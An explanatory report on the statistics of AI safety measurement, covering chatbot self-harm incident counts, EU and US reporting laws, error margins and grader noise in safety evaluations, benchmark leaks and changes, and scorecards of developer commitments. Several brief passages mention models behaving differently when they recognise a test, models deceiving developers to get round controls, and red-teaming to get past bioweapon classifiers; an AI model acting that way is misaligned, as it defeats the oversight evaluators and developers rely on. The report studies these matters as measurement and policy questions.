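To allow for error, the analyst gives each of the four estimates (harm and exposure, before and after) an uncertainty factor u, and assumes a 95% chance that the true value lies between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. A program draws many random values from these ranges and counts how often each trajectory occurs. It counts a draw as unclassifiable if either trend is smaller than about 5%. It also moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend varies between draws.

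Mengesha and colleagues' main example is people in the United States seeking support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They define harm as a response that encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. They searched the AI Incident Database and a similar database run by the OECD, and made their own estimate from company figures and surveys.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
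|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| AI Incident Database, harms within those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | over 5,000-fold |
| OECD database, matching entries | 8 | 77 | nearly 10-fold |
| OECD database, individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |

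Two of the twelve entries for 2025 account for almost all the harm counted in the second row. One is based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other is based on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas across several platforms. Each describes thousands of possible harms instead of one event. Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD's 77 entries, which left three individual cases. Since exposure tripled, the first three rows would mean that harm per conversation rose, the fourth that it stayed the same, and the fifth that it nearly halved.

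Mengesha and colleagues rely on the fifth row. They estimate that the share of these conversations with a harmful response fell from 60% to 33%. With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the program assigned weights of 59% to "mitigating", 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to "escalating".

About 82% of the draws show a fall in harm per conversation. The program lowers that figure to 59% because about 14% show a rise, so the 59% is not the probability that harm per conversation fell. The 95% range runs from a fall of 82% to a rise of 73%. Mengesha and colleagues chose the uncertainty factors by rough judgement, and the result depends on them. If the factor for harm were 3 instead of 2, "unclassifiable" would be the most likely label, at 49%.

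The source of the improvement is a bigger problem. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of harmful responses by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by the share of bad responses. Dividing harm by exposure mostly cancels out the conversations and leaves the share of bad responses. The random draws treat harm and exposure as independent, although here they are not. The share of bad responses comes from OpenAI's own figures for how its models responded to difficult conversations, which Mengesha and colleagues extended to all other chatbots. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore reflects one company's evaluation results.

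### Whether stable bias cancels out

Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than absolute values because stable sources of bias cancel out in a comparison between two periods, provided the method of measurement stays fixed. The algebra supports them. If N is the recorded count, E exposure, h harm per unit of exposure and r the share recorded, then

N₂/N₁ = (E₂/E₁) × (h₂/h₁) × (r₂/r₁)

If the recorded share does not change, the last factor is 1 and drops out.

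Most of the evidence on AI suggests that the share of incidents recorded changes over time. Press coverage surges after a famous case, deepfake incidents now reach the database within days instead of years, and companies keep improving their detection. When the recorded share is small, even a slight change in it has a large effect on the count. A rise from 2% to 3.1% would account for the whole increase from 233 to 362 recorded incidents.

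A developer's own records should be more stable, but they also depend on people noticing problems and reporting them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38% of incidents. If the invented developer had recorded 90% of its incidents in years 1 to 3 and 62% in years 6 to 8, the drop in recording alone would explain its 31% improvement, even if nobody had tried to hide anything.

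Whether the argument works therefore depends on the size of the trend. Evaluators can calculate how much the recorded share would have to change to explain a result and judge whether such a change is plausible. To explain the 80% fall in incidents per use across the industry, the recorded share would have to fall to a fifth of its earlier level, while the 12% fall in OpenAI's figures would require a drop of only about an eighth. The federal crash rate fell by 42%, and it seems unlikely that companies with a legal duty to report suddenly left out that many crashes. The news-based counts of chatbot harm can't show whether harm per conversation rose, because their growth from 2024 to 2025 ranges from threefold to more than 5,000-fold, depending on what one counts.

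### What reporting laws will make public

Mandatory reporting should keep the share of incidents that get recorded much steadier than news coverage does. But little of what is reported under the main AI laws will be made public.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadline is 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that the reports go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to combine them or share them with the public. Most of the reports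 are also some way off, because the duties on high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

California's law on advanced AI covers a handful of developers and a narrow set of events. Developers must report deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights (the files that contain a trained model) or from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They must also report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The EU's definition is based mainly on harm that has already happened, so the same event could count in California but not in the EU. Developers must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are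 in imminent danger. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definition.

Mengesha and colleagues note that neither state requires public disclosure of the reports. The California law provides for a yearly summary to the legislature and governor from 2027, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so it cannot show whether any one developer kept its promise. With thresholds this high, the yearly total may also be close to zero in most years, which would be weak evidence that the risk is low.

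Published counts would also need common counting rules. Sidhu and colleagues say it is unresolved when an incident begins and ends, and whether repeats of the same failure count once or many times. Suppose four of the invented developer's 10 incidents in year 8 came from a single way around its safeguards. If those four count as one, the developer had 7 incidents and met its target. The European Commission's reporting template asks for an incident's start, end and detection dates but does not define them, so two companies could assign similar incidents to different years.

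A developer can publish its usage, its counting rules and the date of each incident without a law requiring it. The main unknown would then be the share of incidents it records. When only one in a million conversations leads to a serious incident, comparing the developer's records with an independent list, such as complaints to a consumer agency, would estimate that share better than checking a random sample of conversations. If 6 of 8 serious incidents on the list were also in the developer's records, the developer would seem to be recording about 75%. With so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from 35% to 97%.

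## Evaluation scores: sampling error and changing tests

Evaluation scores avoid two of the problems with incident counts. Testers decide how many prompts a model gets, so they know the exposure exactly, and they can check every answer. But scores have their own noise, and testers often change the tests.

Suppose the invented developer also runs a safety test of 500 prompts. Last year's model responded safely to 94% of them and this year's model to 96%. The failure rate fell by a third, from 6% to 4%, but several things other than improved safety could explain the drop.

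| Source of variation | Does adding prompts reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Which prompts the testers happened to choose | Yes |
| Randomness in the model's answers | Yes, and so does repeating each prompt |
| The instructions and software tools the model gets | No |
| The grader | No |
| Changes to the test between the two years | No |

### The margin of error on a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible prompts. If a share p of n independent answers is safe, the standard error is

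SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 500 prompts, the standard error is 1.06 points for a score of 94% and 0.88 points for 96%. If the two models answered separate sets of prompts, the variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √(1.06² + 0.88²), or 1.38 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, so the improvement is 2 points plus or minus 2.7, which is compatible with no improvement.

Usually both models answer the same prompts, and some prompts are hard for both. Testers can then compare the models prompt by prompt, which removes the variation they share. Miller's formula for this paired comparison is

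SE of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two models' results. With r = 0.5, the margin shrinks to 1.9 points, so the improvement is just about significant, with a p-value of 0.04.

That result is fragile because it depends on only 24 prompts. A correlation of 0.5 means that both models failed on about 13 prompts, last year's model alone failed on another 17, and this year's alone failed on another 7. McNemar's test treats the 24 prompts that only one model failed as coin tosses, and its exact version gives a p-value of 0.06. *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results (Chandrahas, 2026), uses the exact version whenever two models' results differ on fewer than 25 prompts. The developer has some evidence of a small improvement, but it should not announce one based on the earlier p-value of 0.04.

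To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 94% to 96%, the developer would need about 950 shared prompts, or about 1,860 in each of two separate sets. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for new tests, based on a similar calculation for a gap of 3 points. Even a very large test can fail to separate models with close scores. Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on a test with 14,042 questions and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. He had only the overall scores, so he couldn't run a paired comparison, which might have separated more of the models.

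These margins apply to safety across all prompts of the same kind. If a commitment concerns only the score on one fixed list of prompts, the choice of prompts adds no error and the margin is smaller. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a 2026 report by the US standards agency, calls performance on the fixed list "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider set "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is what matters for safety, because users will enter prompts that are not among the developer's 500.

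### Prompts that resemble each other

The formula for the standard error assumes independent prompts, and rewordings of the same scenario are not independent. Miller adjusts for this with a clustered standard error:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

Here s_ic is the score on prompt i in group c, and s̄ is the average over all prompts. The sum is large when prompts in the same group tend to succeed or fail together. For groups of equal size m with a correlation of ρ within each group, the adjustment multiplies the variance by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the same factor as for correlated years. If the 500 prompts are 50 scenarios, each reworded ten times, and ρ = 0.3, the margin of error on the 94% score grows from 2.1 points to 4.0. The test is then about as precise as one with 135 independent prompts.

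In real tests, the size of the adjustment varies widely. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On another reading test, with about three questions per passage, it was only 10% larger.

### Randomness in the answers

A model may refuse a harmful request and then comply with an identical one. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this in models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A single answer agreed with the verdict from repeated answers 92.5% of the time, and 90.3% at the highest temperature tested (temperature controls how random the answers are). This is a lot of disagreement for a test meant to detect a 2-point change, although errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the overall score and larger models may be more consistent.

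If testers ask each prompt K times and average the results, the variance of the score becomes

(variance between prompts + variance within prompts / K) / n

Sampling several answers per prompt reduces the standard error only if the model's results vary between attempts at the same prompt. If last year's model has a 6% chance of failing each prompt, ten answers per prompt cut the standard error from 1.06 points to 0.34. If it always fails on the same 30 prompts, only adding new prompts reduces the error.

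*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared models in pairs on many tests and found that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, pairing the models and repeating the test reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. It's unclear whether the same holds for safety tests, where a model may refuse most prompts every time. A developer can find out by repeating a small part of its test.

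Testers can also lower the temperature to zero, which makes the answers nearly identical each time. Miller advises against this because it can bias the score. The bias could be serious for safety tests. A model that misbehaves on a prompt 30% of the time may seem safe at temperature zero, because it then gives only its most likely answer.

### Graders

Many safety tests use another language model to decide which answers are harmful. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of the grader's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used each version to grade the same set of answers, which six models had given to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending only on the wording of the instructions, while GPT-4.1's rate varied by 2.1 percentage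 points.

The wording mattered most for copyright, where it changed the rate by 39.6 points. For requests about chemical and biological weapons, it changed the rate by only 4.3 points, but that is still twice the improvement the invented developer wants to report. Zhang had no human verdicts for comparison, so the study can't show which wording was most accurate.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the choice of grader mattered much more than the wording. It analysed 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety test. Differences between three graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%, though another 12.4% came from wording affecting the graders differently. The two studies' results may differ because 94% of the AILuminate answers were clearly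 safe, which left little for wording to change, while Zhang's set included many disputable copyright cases. An evaluator can't assume that either result applies to a new test and should first try several graders and wordings on a small sample.

In the safety test and one other application, Messing found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the real margins were two to three times as wide as reported. Adding prompts makes the understatement worse, because it shrinks the reported margin but not the grader's error. Using three graders and three wordings halved the standard error, at nine times the cost of using one of each. A grader can also score the same question inconsistently, which accounted for 44.7% of the variance in scores in *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026).

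If the same grader marks both models with the same instructions, some of its bias cancels, because a strict grader is strict with both. The bias does not cancel if the grader changes between years, as happened with AILuminate. Its first version used several graders, according to Messing, and since version 1.2 it has used a single one trained by MLCommons, the organisation behind the test. A developer that changes graders should keep the old model's answers and regrade them with the new grader. This costs much less than running the old model again, and it works even if that model is no longer available.

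### Ten attempts at a cyberattack

Many tests of dangerous abilities have far fewer than 500 items. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

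The success rate doubled, but two equally capable versions would differ by at least this much 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would need about 40 attempts with each version. The newer version is probably more capable, since it also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before. Comparing the number of steps completed, rather than the number of completed attacks, would probably detect a difference with fewer attempts, because it includes partial progress. The earlier version got through 22 of the 32 steps on average.

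If a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can carry out such an attack, the difference between 3 and 6 successes hardly matters, because 3 are enough to show that the model can do it.

The usual margin of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is unreliable for small tests. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this margin for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that the resulting intervals were usually too narrow. Even with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers safely 20 times out of 20, the usual formula gives 100% plus or minus zero, although 20 answers can't establish that the model is always safe.

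Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for an observed share p and z = 1.96 is

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 safe answers out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, close to the rule of three's result. For AISI's two results, the intervals are 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%.

Some evaluators already report repeated runs and intervals. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models, describes six runs per task. AISI calculates intervals for its shorter cyber tasks by resampling both tasks and runs. For the simulated network attack, it shades the range from the worst run to the best. Unlike a confidence interval, which would narrow as AISI adds runs, this range tends to widen.

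### Why averaging scores over years is usually wrong

Each year's evaluation score usually describes a different model, so an average over several years combines results from different models rather than repeated measurements of one. Suppose three successive models respond safely to 97%, 97% and 90% of the prompts. The three-year average is 94.7%, which would meet a target of 94% even though the developer's current model fails on one prompt in ten. With 500 prompts, the margin of error on the 90% score is only 2.6 percentage points, so the fall from 97% is much too large to be sampling error.

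The developer can reduce noise within days by adding prompts or repeating runs, so it doesn't need to average scores over years. It makes sense to average repeated runs of one model, or to average the scores of models in use at the same time, weighted by how much people use each.

Even scores reported under one product name may come from different models. According to Epoch AI, an earlier version of Mythos Preview was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while a later version was much better at developing exploits. Some of the public disagreement about the two companies' models came from people citing scores for different versions.

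### When the test itself changes

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task would take a human expert. It measures ability rather than safety, but evaluators use it to judge the risks of AI systems that act on their own. In January 2026, METR expanded its test from 170 to 228 tasks and reran 14 models, and many of the scores changed even though the models were the same (METR, 2026).

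| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Growth between them | 16-fold | 59-fold |

Comparing GPT-4's score on the old test with GPT-5's score on the new one would give 25-fold growth, which doesn't match the growth measured on either test. For all models since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the horizon fell from 165 days on the old test to 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

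In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its calculations. To find the time horizon, it fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

At t = h the probability of success is one half, so h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The software had penalized large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer, so the penalty inflated their horizons, while it tended to lower those of weak models. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones, so the mistake had also exaggerated the growth in horizons from earlier to recent models.

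Suppose a developer had promised not to release a model with a horizon above 9 hours. A model measured at 10 hours in February would have exceeded the limit. A 20% downward correction would put it at 8 hours, within the limit, although nobody had made it safer.

The correction was small compared with the stated uncertainty. GPT-5's interval in January ran from 117 to 480 minutes. But that interval covers only chance variation in the choice of tasks and in the runs, not errors in the calculation, which can shift the scores of all recent models in the same direction. METR keeps a dated log of corrections and additions on its public page, so readers can see which scores they can compare. Any developer that reports progress on a score should do the same.

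### Three ways to keep scores comparable

The most direct solution is to run older models on the new test, but this gets harder with time. METR reran only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available and some needed different software. To show the trend since 2019, it had to combine old scores for the earliest models with new scores for the rest. A developer can keep copies of its own retired models, so it could promise to rerun at least its previous model whenever it changes a test.

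The setup also has to stay the same. When METR moved its old tasks to different evaluation software, two of five models did significantly worse, though three models rerun on the new tasks showed little difference. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its shorter cyber tests to keep results comparable over time. It acknowledges that this limit understates what the newest models can do, and it allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks. A fixed limit is right for measuring a trend, but a commitment about dangerous abilities should use the larger budget, because attackers will not limit themselves to the smaller one.

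Evaluators can also keep a private set of prompts fixed and use it every year. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the US standards agency started testing models in July 2026 on datasets that developers cannot see. Hiding the datasets makes it harder for test items to leak into training data. But a fixed set gradually becomes too easy or irrelevant as models and threats change, and outsiders cannot check whether the hidden prompts are any good.

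Evaluators can also link two tests statistically by estimating how difficult each is. NIST recommends statistical models that estimate an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question. A simple version needs only one AI model that has been run on both tests. Suppose this year's model responds safely to 96% of the old prompts and 90% of a new, harder set. Its odds of a safe response are 24 to 1 on the old prompts and 9 to 1 on the new ones, a factor of 0.375. Last year's model scored 94% on the old prompts, or odds of 15.7 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.375 gives 5.9 to 1, an expected score of about 85% on the new set.

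This assumes that the new prompts are harder for both models by the same factor, which may be false if the new test covers a different kind of risk. The estimate is also imprecise. With 500 prompts in each test and the same correlation of 0.5 on the old one, the 95% interval runs from about 78% to 91%. Running last year's model on the new prompts would give a margin of about 3 points, so linking is a fallback for models that nobody can run any more.

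Evaluators need the statistics even when experts try to write two equally hard tests. On a science test, NIST found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty labels and how difficult the questions were for 22 language models.

### Score limits on saturated and leaked tests

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. AISI has only six cyber tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. METR warns that its time horizon measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. A promise to hold back any model with a time horizon above 24 hours would be nearly unenforceable with METR's test, because no one could show that a model had passed 24 hours.

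Saturation can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the later version of Mythos Preview, and that newer, harder tests revealed a large gap. When a test of dangerous abilities saturates, evaluators should assume that the model may be over the limit until a harder test shows otherwise. A near-perfect score on a test of safe behaviour may only mean that the prompts have become too easy. A commitment with a fixed score limit should therefore specify when the developer must replace the test, for example once two successive models score above 98%.

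Scores can also be wrong because test prompts have leaked into the model's training data. Suppose a model must respond safely to at least 95% of test prompts to pass, and it responds safely to 92% of prompts it has never seen. If 200 of the 500 test prompts were in its training data and it has learned the safe response to all of them, it scores (200 + 0.92 × 300) / 500, or 95.2%, and passes. In a test of dangerous abilities, a leak usually makes the model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. A model that recognises it is being tested can also behave differently, even if it has never seen the prompts.

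Comparing scores on public and private items can reveal a leak, but the result may be ambiguous. When METR left out its public tasks, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7, while most other models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The difference came almost entirely from a few research tasks of a kind that Opus 4.6 generally does well on, and METR suspects it mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. A developer could make this check more informative by writing all the prompts together and randomly assigning each one to the public or private set. A gap between the two scores larger than the margin of error would then be good evidence of a leak.

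## Scorecards of AI developers' commitments

Unlike a test score, which is based on a model's answers, a scorecard grade comes from people who read documents about a company. Most safety commitments are promises to act, so reading documents is the obvious way to check them. The readers add noise, because two careful people can disagree about whether a policy fulfils a promise.

### Scoring the White House commitments

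*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a paper by four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, splits the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. It scores 16 companies (the original 15 and Apple, which signed in 2024) on each indicator, for a total of 480 judgements. A company scores 1 if its own publications up to the end of 2024 show that it met the indicator, and 0 otherwise.

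The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Part of that gap comes from the scoring itself, because one indicator gives a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and most of the companies that earned the point did so through their Frontier Model Forum membership.

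A score of 0 means only that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. Eleven companies scored 0 for protecting their model weights, but describing security measures in detail can weaken them, so some may have kept this commitment without disclosing how. Scores could also overstate what a company had done. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they make no audio or image models. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

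Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently before the whole team settled their disagreements. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%, which the paper calls substantial. But two people who each said yes at random about half the time would agree on about half the judgements. Assuming both researchers said yes about as often as the team did in the final scores, their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.51, or moderate on a widely used scale.

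The two scorers disagreed on about 7 of the 30 indicators for a typical company, and the team settled these disagreements by discussion. Settling them by coin toss would have given each company's score a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Discussion was surely more reliable, but OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is only one indicator, or 3.3 points, so it means very little. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large for scoring noise to explain.

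Small errors can also look like changes in conduct. A preprint of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* listed Microsoft at 83.3%, ten percentage points higher than the published version. Both versions use evidence up to the same date, and the preprint's average for the Frontier Model Forum fits the lower figure, so the 83.3% is probably a typing error. The published paper gives the average for weight security as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. With 16 companies each scored out of three, an average of 22.9% requires 11 of the 48 possible points. If eleven companies scored zero and none scored three, the other five could have earned at most 10 points, so 22.9% would be too high.

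The study covers one date, so it can't show a trend. But the researchers published all 480 scores with their reasons, and another team could repeat the scoring in the same way.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute publishes a new edition of its scorecard about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June. They used company documents, news reports, published test results and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

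Seven reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every reviewer graded every domain. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators and did not score them individually. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, averaged them within each domain and weighted the six domains equally in the overall score.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential so that reviewers can be frank. As a result, outsiders can't calculate how closely the reviewers agreed, which is the main thing they would need to know to interpret a small change. For instance, OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03 points, and the new grade still appears as a C+ in the text of the institute's own results.

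### Who moved, and why

The index began in December 2024. Its first edition gave Anthropic a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F, according to United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*. The next three editions gave these scores.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
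| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |
| Number of indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Number of reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Between the last two editions, the panel, the indicators and the companies' conduct all changed. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman were on the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 panel but not the next one, and Robert Trager joined. The institute kept all 35 indicators and added two under current harms, one on serious incidents and one on military use. It also gave reviewers a summary of new US state laws as background. A reviewer who expects more of companies once a law requires it will give the same conduct a lower grade, even though the grading scale was supposed to be absolute.

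If reviewers' overall grades for the same company have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, or half a letter grade, replacing two of eight reviewers with one newcomer would typically move a company's score by roughly 0.12, even if the six who stayed repeated their earlier grades exactly. The changes for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud are all smaller than that, so they are not evidence of better or worse conduct. Meta's rise of 0.22 and Z.ai's fall of 0.24 are about twice as large, which is suggestive evidence of a change in conduct. The falls of more than 0.5 at xAI and DeepSeek are too large for the new panel to explain in this way.

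Meta moved from sixth place to fourth and xAI from fourth to seventh. Meta answered the survey this time, while xAI stopped answering. Answering is one of the indicators, and 16 of the survey's questions concern whistleblowing, which counts towards governance. xAI's information-sharing grade fell from C to D and its governance grade from D to F, and these two domains probably account for more than half of its fall. xAI's conduct did change, but the change was in what it discloses.

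Meta's grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-, and a reviewer pointed to a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Meta still rose two places in the same edition. xAI already had an F for current harms in December, so its grade could not fall when reviewers of the next edition criticised the company over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

DeepSeek's score from the Future of Life Institute rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47, all within a year. In July 2025 the institute advised DeepSeek to publish a safety framework, and it repeated the advice in both later editions because DeepSeek still had none. DeepSeek's largest gain in December was in information sharing, from F to C-, after that domain had grown from six indicators to ten. The institute had also dropped two tests of how well models withstand attacks, and DeepSeek's grade for current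 harms rose from D- to D+. In the latest edition, reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing information on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation. The changes in DeepSeek's score therefore seem to have come more from the indicators and the reviewers than from anything the company did.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development unilaterally if risks became too high. This was the clearest change in conduct during this period, but it hardly shows in the grades, although one would expect the companies' grades for safety frameworks to fall.

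| Safety frameworks grade | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

Only Google DeepMind's grade fell. Anthropic's rose even though one reviewer judged that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also praised Anthropic's framework as the most detailed, and when a single grade covers the whole domain, added detail can offset a weaker commitment.

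The index also misses recent events. The public learned of the intrusions by Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's models only after the institute stopped collecting evidence, and xAI's framework without numerical limits took effect four weeks after that cut-off.

### Averaging several editions

DeepSeek's average score over the three most recent editions is 0.62, an F. That is probably a fairer description of the company than its December 2025 score of 1.02, because its conduct seems to have changed little while the grading varied. xAI's average is 1.02, a D, which hides that it stopped answering the survey and now has an F.

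An average across editions also combines answers to somewhat different questions. An evaluator can't fix this by recalculating the scores from only the indicators that all editions share, because the reviewers graded whole domains. Averaging also removes less reviewer noise than it seems to, because four people sat on all three panels, and if they share a blind spot, it affects every edition.

An easier fix would be to have each new panel grade two or three companies on the previous edition's evidence, without seeing the old grades. The difference between the two panels' grades would measure how much stricter or more lenient the new panel is. This is the same remedy as running an old model on a new test, and it would probably take each reviewer a few hours.

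Scorecards often change their criteria. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators for the first time and deliberately set a higher standard for useful disclosure. A company that published the same information in 2024 and 2025 could therefore lose points. Raising the standard is reasonable when companies have learned to meet it, but it means the two years' totals can't be compared to show a trend.

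### Developers' own dated goals

A goal with a date is an absolute target for conduct. Anthropic sets such goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and moves old ones to an archive, *Previous goals* (2026). Four of the archived goals are listed below.

| Goal | Date first set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report on keeping customer data for safety monitoring | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
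| Inventory and costs for extremely secure infrastructure | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Systematic checks that training follows Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Internal red-teaming as good as the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

The red-teaming goal is the most ambitious. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests, to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. Its bug bounty offers rewards for getting past the classifiers, and hundreds of outsiders have tried. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to build an internal method that would find at least as much as all the participants combined, and said a report would assess whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

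On 19 October, Anthropic announced that it had met the goal almost three months early. It had compared an automated system, on 8 questions and 3 generations of classifiers, with bounties that ran from April to September. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

This result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 24 combinations are not independent, since each question appears three times, but the system did better on all eight questions. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 times.

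The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the bounties in Anthropic's comparison tested only the classifiers for biological weapons. The best single submission also does not quite measure the collective ability of all participants, who may between them have found many different ways through. Anthropic chose the test, ran it and judged the result. The public evidence is one paragraph that does not explain how Anthropic scored submissions, though the company plans a longer post. The claim is plausible, but Anthropic has an interest in it and no outsider has confirmed it. An outside expert who saw the submissions could probably do so within days without publishing any of them.

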